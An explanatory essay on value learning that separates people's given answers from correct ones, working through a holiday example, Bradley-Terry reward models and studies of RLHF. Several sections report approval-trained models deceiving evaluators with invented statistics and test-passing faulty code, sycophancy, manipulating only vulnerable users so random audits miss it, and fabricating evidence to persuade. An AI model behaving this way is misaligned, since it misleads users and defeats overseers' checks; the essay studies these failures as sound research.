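# Correct answers and given answers to questions about human preferences in value learning

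## Preference questions and the answers people give

Value learning is an approach to building artificial intelligence in which a system learns its goals from people's answers, choices or other behaviour, instead of having programmers write the goals down in advance. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives the usual reason for this approach, which is that human values seem too complex to program explicitly. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes the aim as a system that "learns what I want" and helps him get it. Such help could range from scheduling an appointment to continuing a person's projects after their death.

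The most direct way to learn what someone wants is to ask. A preference question is about which of several outcomes or actions a person prefers or considers better. Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) uses the preference question "Alaska or Bali for your holiday?" to illustrate debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for rival answers in front of a human judge. Suppose the person answering lives in the United States and leaves in ten days. She likes the heat, and she says Bali. She does not know that her new passport, which she needs for Bali but not for Alaska, will arrive too late.

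Her given answer is "Bali", the response she makes and the learner records. The correct answer is the one that accurately states what she wants, whether or not anyone gives it. Here the correct answer is "Alaska", because she would rather holiday in Alaska than be refused a boarding pass.

In one sense she does prefer Bali, even though she can't get there. But the question she faces is where to go, and an assistant that books flights will act on her answer. Irving and Askell accept this mixture of facts and values as normal in such questions, and argue that nobody can cleanly separate the two when building a model of what people want.

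### From answers to scores

A single answer such as "Bali" teaches a learner very little, so the standard procedure collects many answers and looks for a rule that would explain them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made this work for Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task and then watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long. For each pair, they picked the better clip, called the two equal, or said they could not compare them, in which case the team left the pair out of the database. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify with a formula. The team asked for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to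 give in some domains.

Behind the answers the learner supposes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, higher meaning better. Nobody observes those numbers. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects them to choices. It makes the probability that a person picks A over B the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

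If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scored option a chance of about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding a hundred to both scores doesn't change the prediction. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

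If the traveller answers the holiday question ten times over a few days, in slightly different wordings, before she hears about the passport, she might pick Bali eight times and Alaska twice. The best-fitting scores then give Bali an 80% chance of being picked, which requires Bali to score about 1.4 higher than Alaska, for example 2.4 for Bali and 1 for Alaska.

With two destinations, this calculation can be done by hand. But a chatbot can produce so many replies that developers need a way to score outputs no one has compared yet. They therefore train a reward model, which learns from given answers to predict which output a person will prefer, and use its scores to guide the chatbot's training. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls preference data "the proxy signal" that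 developers use because they cannot write down precisely what people want from a model.

Training pushes the reward model towards predicting the answers people gave. For each recorded answer, the training procedure penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to that answer. The penalty is close to zero when the model confidently predicted the recorded answer and large when it confidently predicted a different one. Christiano and colleagues describe the penalty as measuring the gap between the predictions and "the actual human labels", which are the given answers.

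Suppose a holiday in Bali is worth 3 to the traveller, a holiday in Alaska 1, and a trip that ends at the check-in desk 0. Given the state of her passport, choosing Bali would get her only as far as the check-in desk, so the correct scores are 0 for Bali and 1 for Alaska. A reward model with those scores would give her a 27% probability of saying Bali, and its average penalty against her ten recorded answers would be about 1.11. The model that scores Bali at 2.4 has an average penalty of 0.50, and a model that gives each answer a 50% probability has one of 0.69. The training procedure would therefore reject the correct scores and rank them below scores that carry no information about her. This is not a malfunction, because the procedure is designed to predict what she will say, and she usually says Bali.

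The 2017 method allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people occasionally slip even when the choice is obvious. This accounts for someone who presses the wrong key. It cannot correct the traveller's error, because her answers lean towards Bali whenever she answers in ignorance.

More data would not reveal it either. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a result of this kind for people who see only part of a situation. They model a person who forms a belief about what she cannot see and then tends to choose whatever has the higher expected value under that belief. If the traveller thinks there is an 80% chance that her passport will come, Bali is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to her, which is the score the learner arrived at. In their setting, where the situation fully determines what the person sees, a learner that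 has unlimited comparisons but doesn't account for what she cannot see learns how good things look to her, so more answers from the traveller would only make the estimate of 2.4 more precise.

Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI system that installs software for a user and can suppress error messages. A user who sees a clean log may conclude that the installation succeeded and prefer that run to one with a visible error, even though both installations failed. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption that people choose in this nearly rational way is false, but they call it optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

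Careful writers on reward models already know this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says explicitly that the Bradley-Terry model does not imply that human values are literally a single number or follow a logistic curve. The model is a convenient way to turn comparisons into something a computer can optimise. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) adds that a reward model learns to rank two options, not what makes a response good in an absolute sense, so it may rely on surface patterns such as length or politeness.

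A reward model can be poor even at predicting the answers people give. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how well automatic evaluators predict users' choices between two responses from an assistant that stores memories about them. Always guessing the more common choice would have been right 55.0% of the time. A leading language model acting as judge was right 58.1% of the time, one off-the-shelf reward model with access to the stored memories 52.9%, and the researchers' own predictor 67.0%. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favour jargon and vague claims more than people do.

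Those are failures to match what people say, and engineers can work on them with better data and models. The passport problem is different, because a reward model that predicted the traveller perfectly would still send her to Bali. The 2026 test counts a prediction as accurate when it agrees with the user's choice, so an evaluator would have lost points for giving a better answer than the user's.

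### Why people give the wrong answer

Irving and Askell wrote their paper to persuade social scientists to work on AI safety, and it clearly describes the gap between the answers people give and the correct ones. They start by roughly defining human values as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection", with allowance for differences between groups.

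The two parts of the definition are in tension. The traveller chooses Bali partly because she likes warm weather and partly because she has a false belief about her passport. The correction is supposed to remove the false belief and leave the liking for warm weather. Whether it does depends on what "suitably" means, and the definition leaves open who decides that. The standard is still the person's own. Irving and Askell set aside whether some actions are good in a universal sense, regardless of what people think, because that sort of goodness is not yet available as a target for training. "Alaska" is therefore the correct answer about the traveller's preferences, whatever the merits of Alaska itself.

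They give four reasons why direct answers will not be reliably correct.

People have cognitive biases and ethical ones, such as favouring their own group. Irving and Askell expect a direct question to draw mostly on fast, intuitive judgement, when the better target is a mixture of intuition and slow deliberation. The 2017 contractors took three to five seconds per answer, which left little time for deliberation. A traveller may say Bali only because they have just seen a friend's beach photographs.

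People may answer a preference question wrongly because they lack knowledge, as in the passport example. A harder example from the paper is whether a particular injury amounts to medical malpractice, which may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. Some questions could require knowledge of more fields than any one person has mastered or, with sufficiently advanced AI, expertise that no human has. A learner that corrects a given answer using one fact may also have to correct it again when it learns the next, as the holiday example shows. In the imagined debate over the two destinations, one side objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and the other replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. That reply makes Bali the better choice again for someone leaving in a month, but changes nothing for someone leaving in ten days.

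People can only do a limited amount of reasoning. The paper's examples are playing chess and Go and designing the best transit system for a city. Even informed, unprejudiced people can fail at these because there is too much to work out. Similarly, a traveller with every fare, forecast and connection for two destinations might still pick the trip she would like less because she gave up before working through all the information.

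The last reason is that the correct answer sometimes depends on a community. In a trust game, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. The correct thing may be to return at least half in one community and a different amount in another. Irving and Askell suggest that a researcher could find out what is correct in a community by asking a group of earlier players how much the trustee *should* return, but not by asking them how much most trustees *do* return. This case doesn't fit well with the other three. A biased, ignorant or overtaxed person would give a better answer with more information or more thought, but the trustee may already be thinking clearly and be asking the wrong people, or asking the right people the wrong question.

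The two authors conclude from these cases that a person may be unable to provide the right answer, but they still believe it "exists as a meaningful concept". The rest of their argument depends on this claim. They propose to define the right answer as the one the person would give if their biases were pointed out and they had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. They identify this with the philosophical idea of reflective equilibrium.

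Irving and Askell write "believe", which is accurate because they offer examples and no proof. The examples do not all support the claim equally well. Missing knowledge supports it best, because anyone can tell the traveller about the passport and see whether her answer changes. If it does, and she thanks the person who told her, it is hard to maintain that her first answer was right and that there was nothing to be wrong about. No such test exists for a question that would take a thousand years of thought, and Irving and Askell concede that it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual humans.

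### No right answer?

Many people who work with preference data would object to calling any answer "correct". Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course that accompanies the textbook, describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer". A mathematics problem has a solution, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. But Lambert shows his audience two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot, and there does seem to be no right answer to which is better.

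When someone is asked which of two goldfish poems she prefers, there may well be no wrong answer. If she likes one more, has missed nothing in either, and would not change her mind on a second reading, it is difficult to see what she could be mistaken about. But a question can have a wrong answer even if there is no answer key. No reference book lists the correct holiday for a traveller, yet she can choose the wrong one if she is mistaken about what it would be like. An answer can be incorrect whenever it depends on something the person could be mistaken about, and the answers to most important questions depend on many such things.

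People already distinguish between correct and given answers in everyday life. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from a refrigerator that contains lemonade but no orange juice. Most people would bring the lemonade, reasoning that the friend would ask for it if she could see into the refrigerator. A helper who treated her given answer, orange juice, as final would bring her nothing, which would not be more respectful.

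Unlike the reward model for the holiday question, the helper took the request as evidence about what her friend wanted, added a fact that the friend lacked, and worked out what the friend would have said. She could be wrong, since the friend might need the juice for a cake or dislike lemonade. But she can only be wrong if there is a correct answer about what the friend wants. Here she can easily check by asking the friend, who is in the next room, and little is at stake. The example shows that people make and accept such corrections all the time when one plain fact is missing. It does not justify overruling a friend who has all the facts and still wants something else.

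### Distinctions that look similar

Economists have long separated stated preferences, what people say they want, from revealed preferences, what their choices show. A choice can rest on the same false belief as a statement, so the revealed preference is not necessarily the correct answer. The traveller who says Bali will also pay to go there because of the same false belief, and a learner that relied on her choices instead of her answers would make the same error.

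Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared people's choices with their written instructions as evidence of their preferences. They had 267 people choose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, received the 13 choices, and another received the instructions. Both then predicted what the same person would pick in 13 new pairs. The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time and the agent with the instructions 71%. Two choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. Much of the gap came from people's difficulty putting their preferences into words, since it nearly disappeared when an AI facing the same choices wrote the instructions.

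This is useful to anyone building an assistant, but it is not evidence that choices are correct answers. The experiment measured both agents against people's choices, so both were predicting given data from given data. Some of the lottery pairs also show a well-known inconsistency. Many people choose a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $40 (the dollar amounts are illustrative). When both chances are divided by four, to 25% and 20%, many of the same people switch to the $40. Standard expected utility theory does not permit the switch, since scaling both chances by the same factor should leave the preference unchanged. Whether the switch is an error or a reasonable dislike of losing a certainty is disputed, and observing people's choices will not settle it.

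Insincerity is a separate problem. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or what it is socially desirable to say. A traveller might say she prefers Alaska because her brother-in-law runs a lodge there. Economists have a decent remedy, which is to tie people's pay to their answers. Ellis and Huang paid a bonus based on one randomly drawn decision, which could be made by either agent or by the person later on, so anyone who misled an agent risked reducing their own bonus.

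Payment makes people's answers sincere, but not necessarily correct. The participants also had to pick which of the two agents would act for them, with money at stake, and the share who picked the one that predicted them better was not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing. Despite the incentive to answer carefully, roughly half were wrong about themselves. The traveller who says Bali is likewise sincere but wrong. An answer can also be insincere but correct, as when the traveller says Alaska only to please her brother-in-law, but her passport makes it the right answer anyway.

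Whether one person's answer is correct is a separate question from how to combine the answers of a group. Much discussion of AI and human values starts with whose values to use, which is a real difficulty. Lambert cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting rule can turn individual preferences into a collective one while meeting a few basic conditions of fairness. But Arrow's problem arises after the individual answers have been collected, and it would remain even if every answer were correct. Irving and Askell expect people to go on disagreeing even after ideal reflection, but they write mainly about a single person because the problem is already hard in that case. The holiday question, for example, involves one traveller and no conflict of interest, and the learner still recommends the wrong trip.

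Asking more people does not solve this problem either. Averaging many answers cancels errors that point in different directions, but not an error that everyone shares, such as one caused by an out-of-date page about passport delivery times. Irving and Askell mention Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result showing that a majority does better than its individual members when each is more likely to be right than wrong, and worse when each is more likely to be wrong.

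## The argument for aiming at correct answers

A developer could still settle for given answers because they are on record, anyone can check whether a system matches them, and a system that follows them never substitutes its own judgment for its user's. The argument for aiming at correct answers instead has three premises. A learner that copies people's answers also copies their errors. A system that searches for the option people rate highest tends to find one they have overrated. A system scored by people's answers can raise its score by changing the people who give them. Each premise faces a serious objection, and at least one of the objections succeeds.

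### The limit on imitation

In Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano removes every practical obstacle to learning what a person wants. The learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. It only has to find a reasonable approximation of what she wants. He thinks the problem is still wide open, because the table includes her mistakes without marking them. The more accurately a learner models her, the more accurately it repeats her mistakes, and a perfect model leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther".

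A perfect copy of the traveller would be useless to her as an adviser, because it would repeat her mistakes. To advise her better than she advises herself, a learner needs an explicit model of her errors, so that it can tell which parts of her behaviour to disregard. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair". The simple error models he describes treat her choices as good ones with random noise added, much as the Bradley-Terry model does. He accepts that this works in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally, but doubts that it will work for designing a city or running a company. A developer can't train a better error model in the usual way, by rewarding accurate prediction, because a record of behaviour alone doesn't show which parts are mistakes.

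A copy is often more accurate than the person it imitates, and a critic could raise this as an objection. Suppose a doctor reads a certain kind of scan correctly nine times in ten, and her misses are random lapses. A copy that always gives her usual reading is right every time. But this copy has a built-in error model, which treats her rare answers as the wrong ones. That assumption is backwards for the traveller, whose two answers of Alaska out of ten were the right ones. A copy that reproduced her inconsistency would be right a fifth of the time, and one that always gave her most common answer would never be right.

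A better objection is that people can recognise good work that they couldn't produce. The contractors who taught a simulated robot to do a backflip could not have controlled its joints themselves, but they could recognise a backflip. A system that searches for whatever people judge to be good can therefore outperform them at the task. I see no way around this objection, and it limits the premise. Imitation caps a system at human judgement, which on many tasks is well above human performance. But the system learned the backflip by searching, and searching against a fallible judge creates a problem that imitation doesn't have.

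### Selection finds the overrated options

Suppose an assistant can choose among 1,000 holidays. Their true values to the traveller follow a standard normal distribution, so the average holiday is worth 0 and about two-thirds are worth between −1 and 1. Her rating of each one is its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The assistant books the holiday she rates highest.

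The best of the thousand is worth about 3.2. The one she rates highest has a rating of about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3. Her ratings combine the variance of the true values (1) with the variance of her errors (1), so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and 3.24 × 1.41 is about 4.6. True value accounts for half of the variance in her ratings, so the true value is on average half the rating. In general, if her errors have a standard deviation of s, that fraction is 1/(1 + s²).

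If her errors have a standard deviation of 3, the top-rated holiday's rating rises to about 10.3, but its true value is only about 1.0. The assistant books it, and she expects a much better holiday than she will get.

Her errors in this example average zero across the thousand holidays, so a researcher who checked a random sample would find no bias in her judgement. However, she overrates the holiday the assistant books by an average of 2.3 in the first case and 9.2 in the second. This happens without anyone trying to fool her, because selecting for high ratings partly selects for large overestimates.

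So far the example shows that she will be disappointed, but not that the rating is the wrong target. A holiday worth 1.0 is still better than a random one. Searching harder still helps, since with a million holidays and the same large errors, the winner would be worth about 1.5. Because she judges every holiday equally badly, the top-rated one is the best bet available. A learner that aimed at true value would lower the rating of 10.3 to an estimate of 1.0 and then book the same trip.

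Aiming at correct answers and aiming at given answers lead to different results when some judgements are much worse than others. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values turn up far more often than in a normal distribution. If a person's errors in rating holidays are heavy-tailed and the holidays' true values are not, the highest ratings consist almost entirely of error. As the search covers more holidays, the expected value of the top-rated one then falls back towards that of a holiday picked at random.

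Suppose, as a rough imitation of a heavy tail, that her errors have a standard deviation of 1 for 990 of the holidays and 30 for the other ten, which have beautiful websites and no reviews. If the assistant considers a random shortlist of ten holidays, it books one worth about 1.0 on average. If it considers all thousand, it nearly always books one of the ten with beautiful websites. That holiday has a rating of about 46 but a true value of about 0.05, so she is worse off than if the assistant had chosen from the shortlist.

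A learner that treated her ratings as evidence of true value, and knew which ones to distrust, would divide the 46 by about 900 and book one of the other 990 holidays, worth about 2.3. This is the strongest form of the case for correct answers that I know of, because the person, the ratings and the holidays stay the same and only the target differs. But the case depends on the learner knowing which judgements are unreliable, which requires the error model that Christiano found so hard to supply.

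Errors can also be systematic. People's choices reflect where an option leads as well as what it is worth in itself. A traveller would rather be at the airport than at home because the airport comes before the beach, and a learner that credits the airport itself might keep her there. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives a formal version with three states: a waiting state with no reward, a middle state with a reward of −1 per step, and a goal with a large reward. If the goal's reward is 20 and the wait lasts about a hundred steps, repeatedly going for the goal earns roughly 0.19 per step. If the learner wrongly assigns the middle state a reward of 1, a twentieth of the goal's, staying there forever looks like the best plan, at 1 per step, but actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

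Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem in 2017 with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player climbs a ladder to reach a key. Their system climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Van Roy's explanation is that people had preferred clips that showed progress towards the key, and the system learned to treat progress as the goal. The mistake was to treat people's answers, none of which were wrong, as the target rather than as evidence about it. One proposed repair is to change the model of choice so that it includes how promising the end of each clip looks.

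### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval produces this kind of gap with real evaluators. It used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

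The team trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences and once with one built from judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, after a pilot study showed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
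|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how changes in reward alter a model's behaviour, reports that correctness changed little, falling by 1.8 points, while approval rose by 9.4. The trained models had learned to invent convincing statistics and to defend wrong answers with consistent arguments, whereas the original model might argue for one answer and then give another. They also wrote tangled programs that passed every test the students thought of.

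Evaluator carelessness doesn't explain the result, because evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Hurried training labels don't explain it either, at least for the task-specific reward model, whose data came from people with no time limit. In the most telling comparison, reported in an appendix, Wen and colleagues trained models with actual correctness as the reward. The models became more correct and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. These were small models of their time and the tasks had answer keys, so the figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect in current systems, but they show that the choice of target made the difference.

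Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a case closer to the holiday question. A chatbot advised simulated customers who wanted, say, a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see the full specifications. The team scored a purchase −1 if it failed the customer's requirement, and otherwise scored it higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product. When they trained the chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while purchase scores fell below zero. In one exchange, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

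The team then had the evaluators rate the advice after seeing a simulation of what the customer got. Satisfaction and real value now rose together. The simulated outcome didn't depend on what the chatbot had told the customer, so raising false hopes could not improve the chatbot's ratings. A weakness is that a language model played the customers and evaluators during training, although a separate study with human participants also favoured the later ratings. This is good news for someone who wants to keep using given answers, since asking the traveller at the check-in desk gets a much better answer than asking her on the sofa. But the reason to ask her at the desk is that her answer is more likely to be correct.

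*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports the same pattern in language. After RLHF, the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48% to more than four in five. In a shopping test, all four measured kinds of misleading talk also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements).

Much of the recent work concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the belief is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how RLHF can increase it. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × reward) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, where β measures how strongly training favours higher reward. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time and the reward model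 scores agreement one point higher than correction. After training, the model will agree 40% of the time if β is 1 and 83% of the time if β is 3. A model that never agreed with the claim before training would not start to, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's wrong belief. They added such beliefs to factual questions and had publicly available reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. So approval usually favoured the truth here, and optimising for it did harm mainly where it didn't. They add that under strong optimisation a few agreeing replies with extremely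 high scores can reverse the result even where correction scores higher on average, much as the ten holidays with beautiful websites did.

They propose subtracting a penalty whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of one point would bring agreement back to 20%. Whoever applies the penalty has to know which beliefs are false, so the repair partly switches the target to correct answers.

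Some sycophancy appears before models are trained on human approval, so the usual explanation, that approval training creates it because people like agreement, is too simple. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five families, from the raw model that has only learned to predict text to the released product. The raw models already shifted their answers towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger said to be nearly always wrong. Later training added a tendency to give way in conversation. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the raw models mostly kept a correct answer, while the released ones dropped more than half of the answers they had held only loosely.

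In one family of models, this habit was worst after supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to imitate example replies, and later preference training reduced it. The study used multiple-choice questions and small models, so its results may not carry over to systems that reason before they answer. Still, they weaken both the claim that approval is the only cause and the hope that imitation would avoid the problem.

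### Changing the person who answers

Selection exploits errors that people already make. A system that talks to people can also produce new ones.

Arbital describes a pill that makes whoever takes it believe that secretly murdering children is right, and argues that nobody should reason "if I take this pill, murder will be all right, so this is a great pill to take". A pill can change how many apples someone thinks are on a table without changing the number of apples. On this view, it can likewise change what someone thinks is right without changing what is right. Eliezer Yudkowsky's theory, set out on Arbital, ties what is right for a person to how her present way of deciding would develop with more knowledge and better arguments. If she took the pill, she would want something other than what is right.

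If a traveller's trip to Bali fails, a pill that makes her adore check-in desks could lead her to call the trip a success. A value-learning system scored by the answers she gives afterwards therefore has an incentive to give her the pill. Aiming the system at what she is right to want now removes that incentive.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users in conversation. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would probably have missed the manipulation.

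Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, explicitly rewarded a model for changing its listener's mind. Using records of historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, they gave one model, playing the prosecutor, three turns to persuade another, playing a juror, to convict. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's stated probability of convicting. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the team could count the claims it invented. Against a sceptical juror who started at 0.1, training increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86, close to the maximum of 0.9. The number of invented claims increased from about one per trial to more than six.

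Honest methods worked as well. Logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication. Combining guidance on acceptable tactics with penalties for other tactics gave the best balance between persuasion and honesty.

The jurors in that experiment were software, but AI systems have also persuaded real people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved ratings by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further, although the debaters had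 picked the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Volume seems to explain much of the AI systems' advantage. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held them to human speed and message length, they made only about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated with participants' sense that the other side had made things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

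Among the people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about elections but much less so about value learning, because a system scored at the end of the conversation gets credit for the full 12.9 points, and the person faces the consequences of whatever she did before the effect faded.

People may also come to prefer the source that misleads them. In a live study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that a sycophantic model left people about one rating point more convinced that they were in the right in a conflict, and half a point less willing to repair it. They also rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Training on any of those ratings would favour the sycophantic model.

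One objection to a rule against all influence on people's answers is that it would forbid much useful advice, which is often meant to change those answers. Telling the traveller about her passport changes her answer from Bali to Alaska, and few people would call that manipulation. Some preferences may also not exist until somebody asks about them.

I think the objection is right about influence but doesn't refute the premise that a score based on given answers rewards a useful fact and a useful lie equally if they change the answer equally. To prefer the fact, a developer needs a standard that doesn't depend on the answer given. Arbital's standard counts arguments that would change a person's mind for good reasons and excludes anything that just hacks her brain, such as a hypnotic pattern of spirals. Everyone can tell these apart in the passport case, but they may not be able to in a fourteen-minute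 conversation containing 37 claims.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the verdict

Suppose a developer accepts all this and decides to train a system to give correct answers, even when no human can check them. The system already has a detailed internal model of the world, in which the traveller's passport arrives late. The developer trains it to answer questions in plain English and grades its answers by comparing them with those of careful human judges.

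Two different systems could do well in this training. One finds the relevant fact in its own model of the world and reports it, while the other works out what the judges would conclude from the evidence they have and reports that. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called these the direct translator and the human simulator in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center. They called the problem of getting the direct translator "eliciting latent knowledge". Two years earlier, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had raised the similar worry that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best.

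The two systems give identical answers when the judges are right, so their scores differ only on questions the judges get wrong, where the simulator scores higher. If the judges make 100 mistakes in 10,000 training questions, a perfect simulator scores 10,000 and a perfect translator scores 9,900. A developer who picks the system with the higher score gets one that will tell the traveller her passport is on its way whenever a well-informed human would have thought so.

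A developer could drop every question on which the judges might be mistaken. The translator would then no longer be at a disadvantage, but both systems would score equally well, and the developer still wouldn't know which one the training had produced. Training might favor the translator as the simpler system, since it doesn't need a working model of a human being. But language models learn to predict human writing before they learn anything else, so much of the simulator may already be in place.

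Early attempts to look inside the system have had mixed results. Other researchers had trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect deliberately planted flaws in a model's programs. It scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their approval-trained model, it did little better than chance. Wei and colleagues instead asked their prosecutor models whether claims the models had invented were true. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising the same claims as false. So a system trained to persuade a listener may gradually lose the knowledge that a developer hopes to extract from it.

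### Imitation, approval or obedience instead

Someone could accept every premise of this argument and still conclude that a system should not aim at correct answers. If correct answers are so hard to identify, a system that aims at them will in practice aim at its own opinion of what is correct, and will treat that opinion as grounds for overruling people. A less ambitious target may be safer. The three main candidates are imitating what people do, taking only actions that a human overseer approves of, and obeying instructions while leaving people free to correct the system or switch it off.

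Critics of imitation usually understate its advantages. A learner that copies the traveller considers only the few holidays she would consider, so it never finds the ones she misjudges most badly. In the example with the beautiful websites, choosing from a shortlist of ten gave her a holiday worth 1.0, while a full search by rating gave her one worth 0.05. Imitation is therefore much better if the learner cannot tell which of her judgements to distrust. If it can, aiming at true value would get her a holiday worth 2.3, more than twice what imitation gets her. The better target depends on how good the error model is, which may differ between kinds of decision.

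Approval is harder to defend as a safe target. Its appeal is that a person looks at each action before it happens. People did this in Wen and colleagues' experiments, with money at stake and tools to help them, yet they approved up to 70% of the wrong outputs after the model was trained. Approval is safest for small, slow steps whose consequences the overseer can see, but in those cases the approved answer and the correct one rarely differ.

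A system that obeys people and accepts their corrections protects them against the errors they notice. This is very valuable, especially if the system is badly wrong about their values. But it protects them much less against errors they can't see, and not at all if the system has talked them out of objecting.

It is also hard to say why an obedient system would ever ask a question. Van Roy suggests that the story of King Midas could have ended well if the genie had been unsure what the king really wanted and had checked whether he meant food as well. But if the genie's target is the king's words, it has nothing to be unsure about. Checking makes sense only if the wish is fallible evidence of something else. The safe fallback in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, where a system that recognises a doubtful question holds off and leaves it to further human deliberation, also assumes that some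 answers are better than others.

The rival view is right that aiming at correct answers doesn't entitle a system to act on them over someone's objection. Deciding what a system should estimate is separate from deciding who has the final say. An assistant can conclude that the traveller should go to Alaska, tell her about the passport and let her choose. In most cases she will then give the correct answer herself. If she still says Bali, the assistant learns that she may know a faster way to get a passport, or may care less about being turned away than it assumed.

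## Why correct answers cannot be inferred from given answers alone

A learner that knew which of the traveller's answers to distrust could send her to Alaska. It cannot work this out from her record alone, because her mistakes do not stand out from her other answers. Watching her for longer or asking her more questions would not make them stand out.

Christiano's easy goal inference problem isolates the difficulty by assuming unlimited computing power and a complete table of a person's behaviour. Even a complete table does not record which answers are mistakes. The traveller's table would include her answer when she knows nothing about her passport (Bali), her answer after a friend has told her about it (Alaska), and the answers she would give after a bottle of wine or a month of reading about glaciers.

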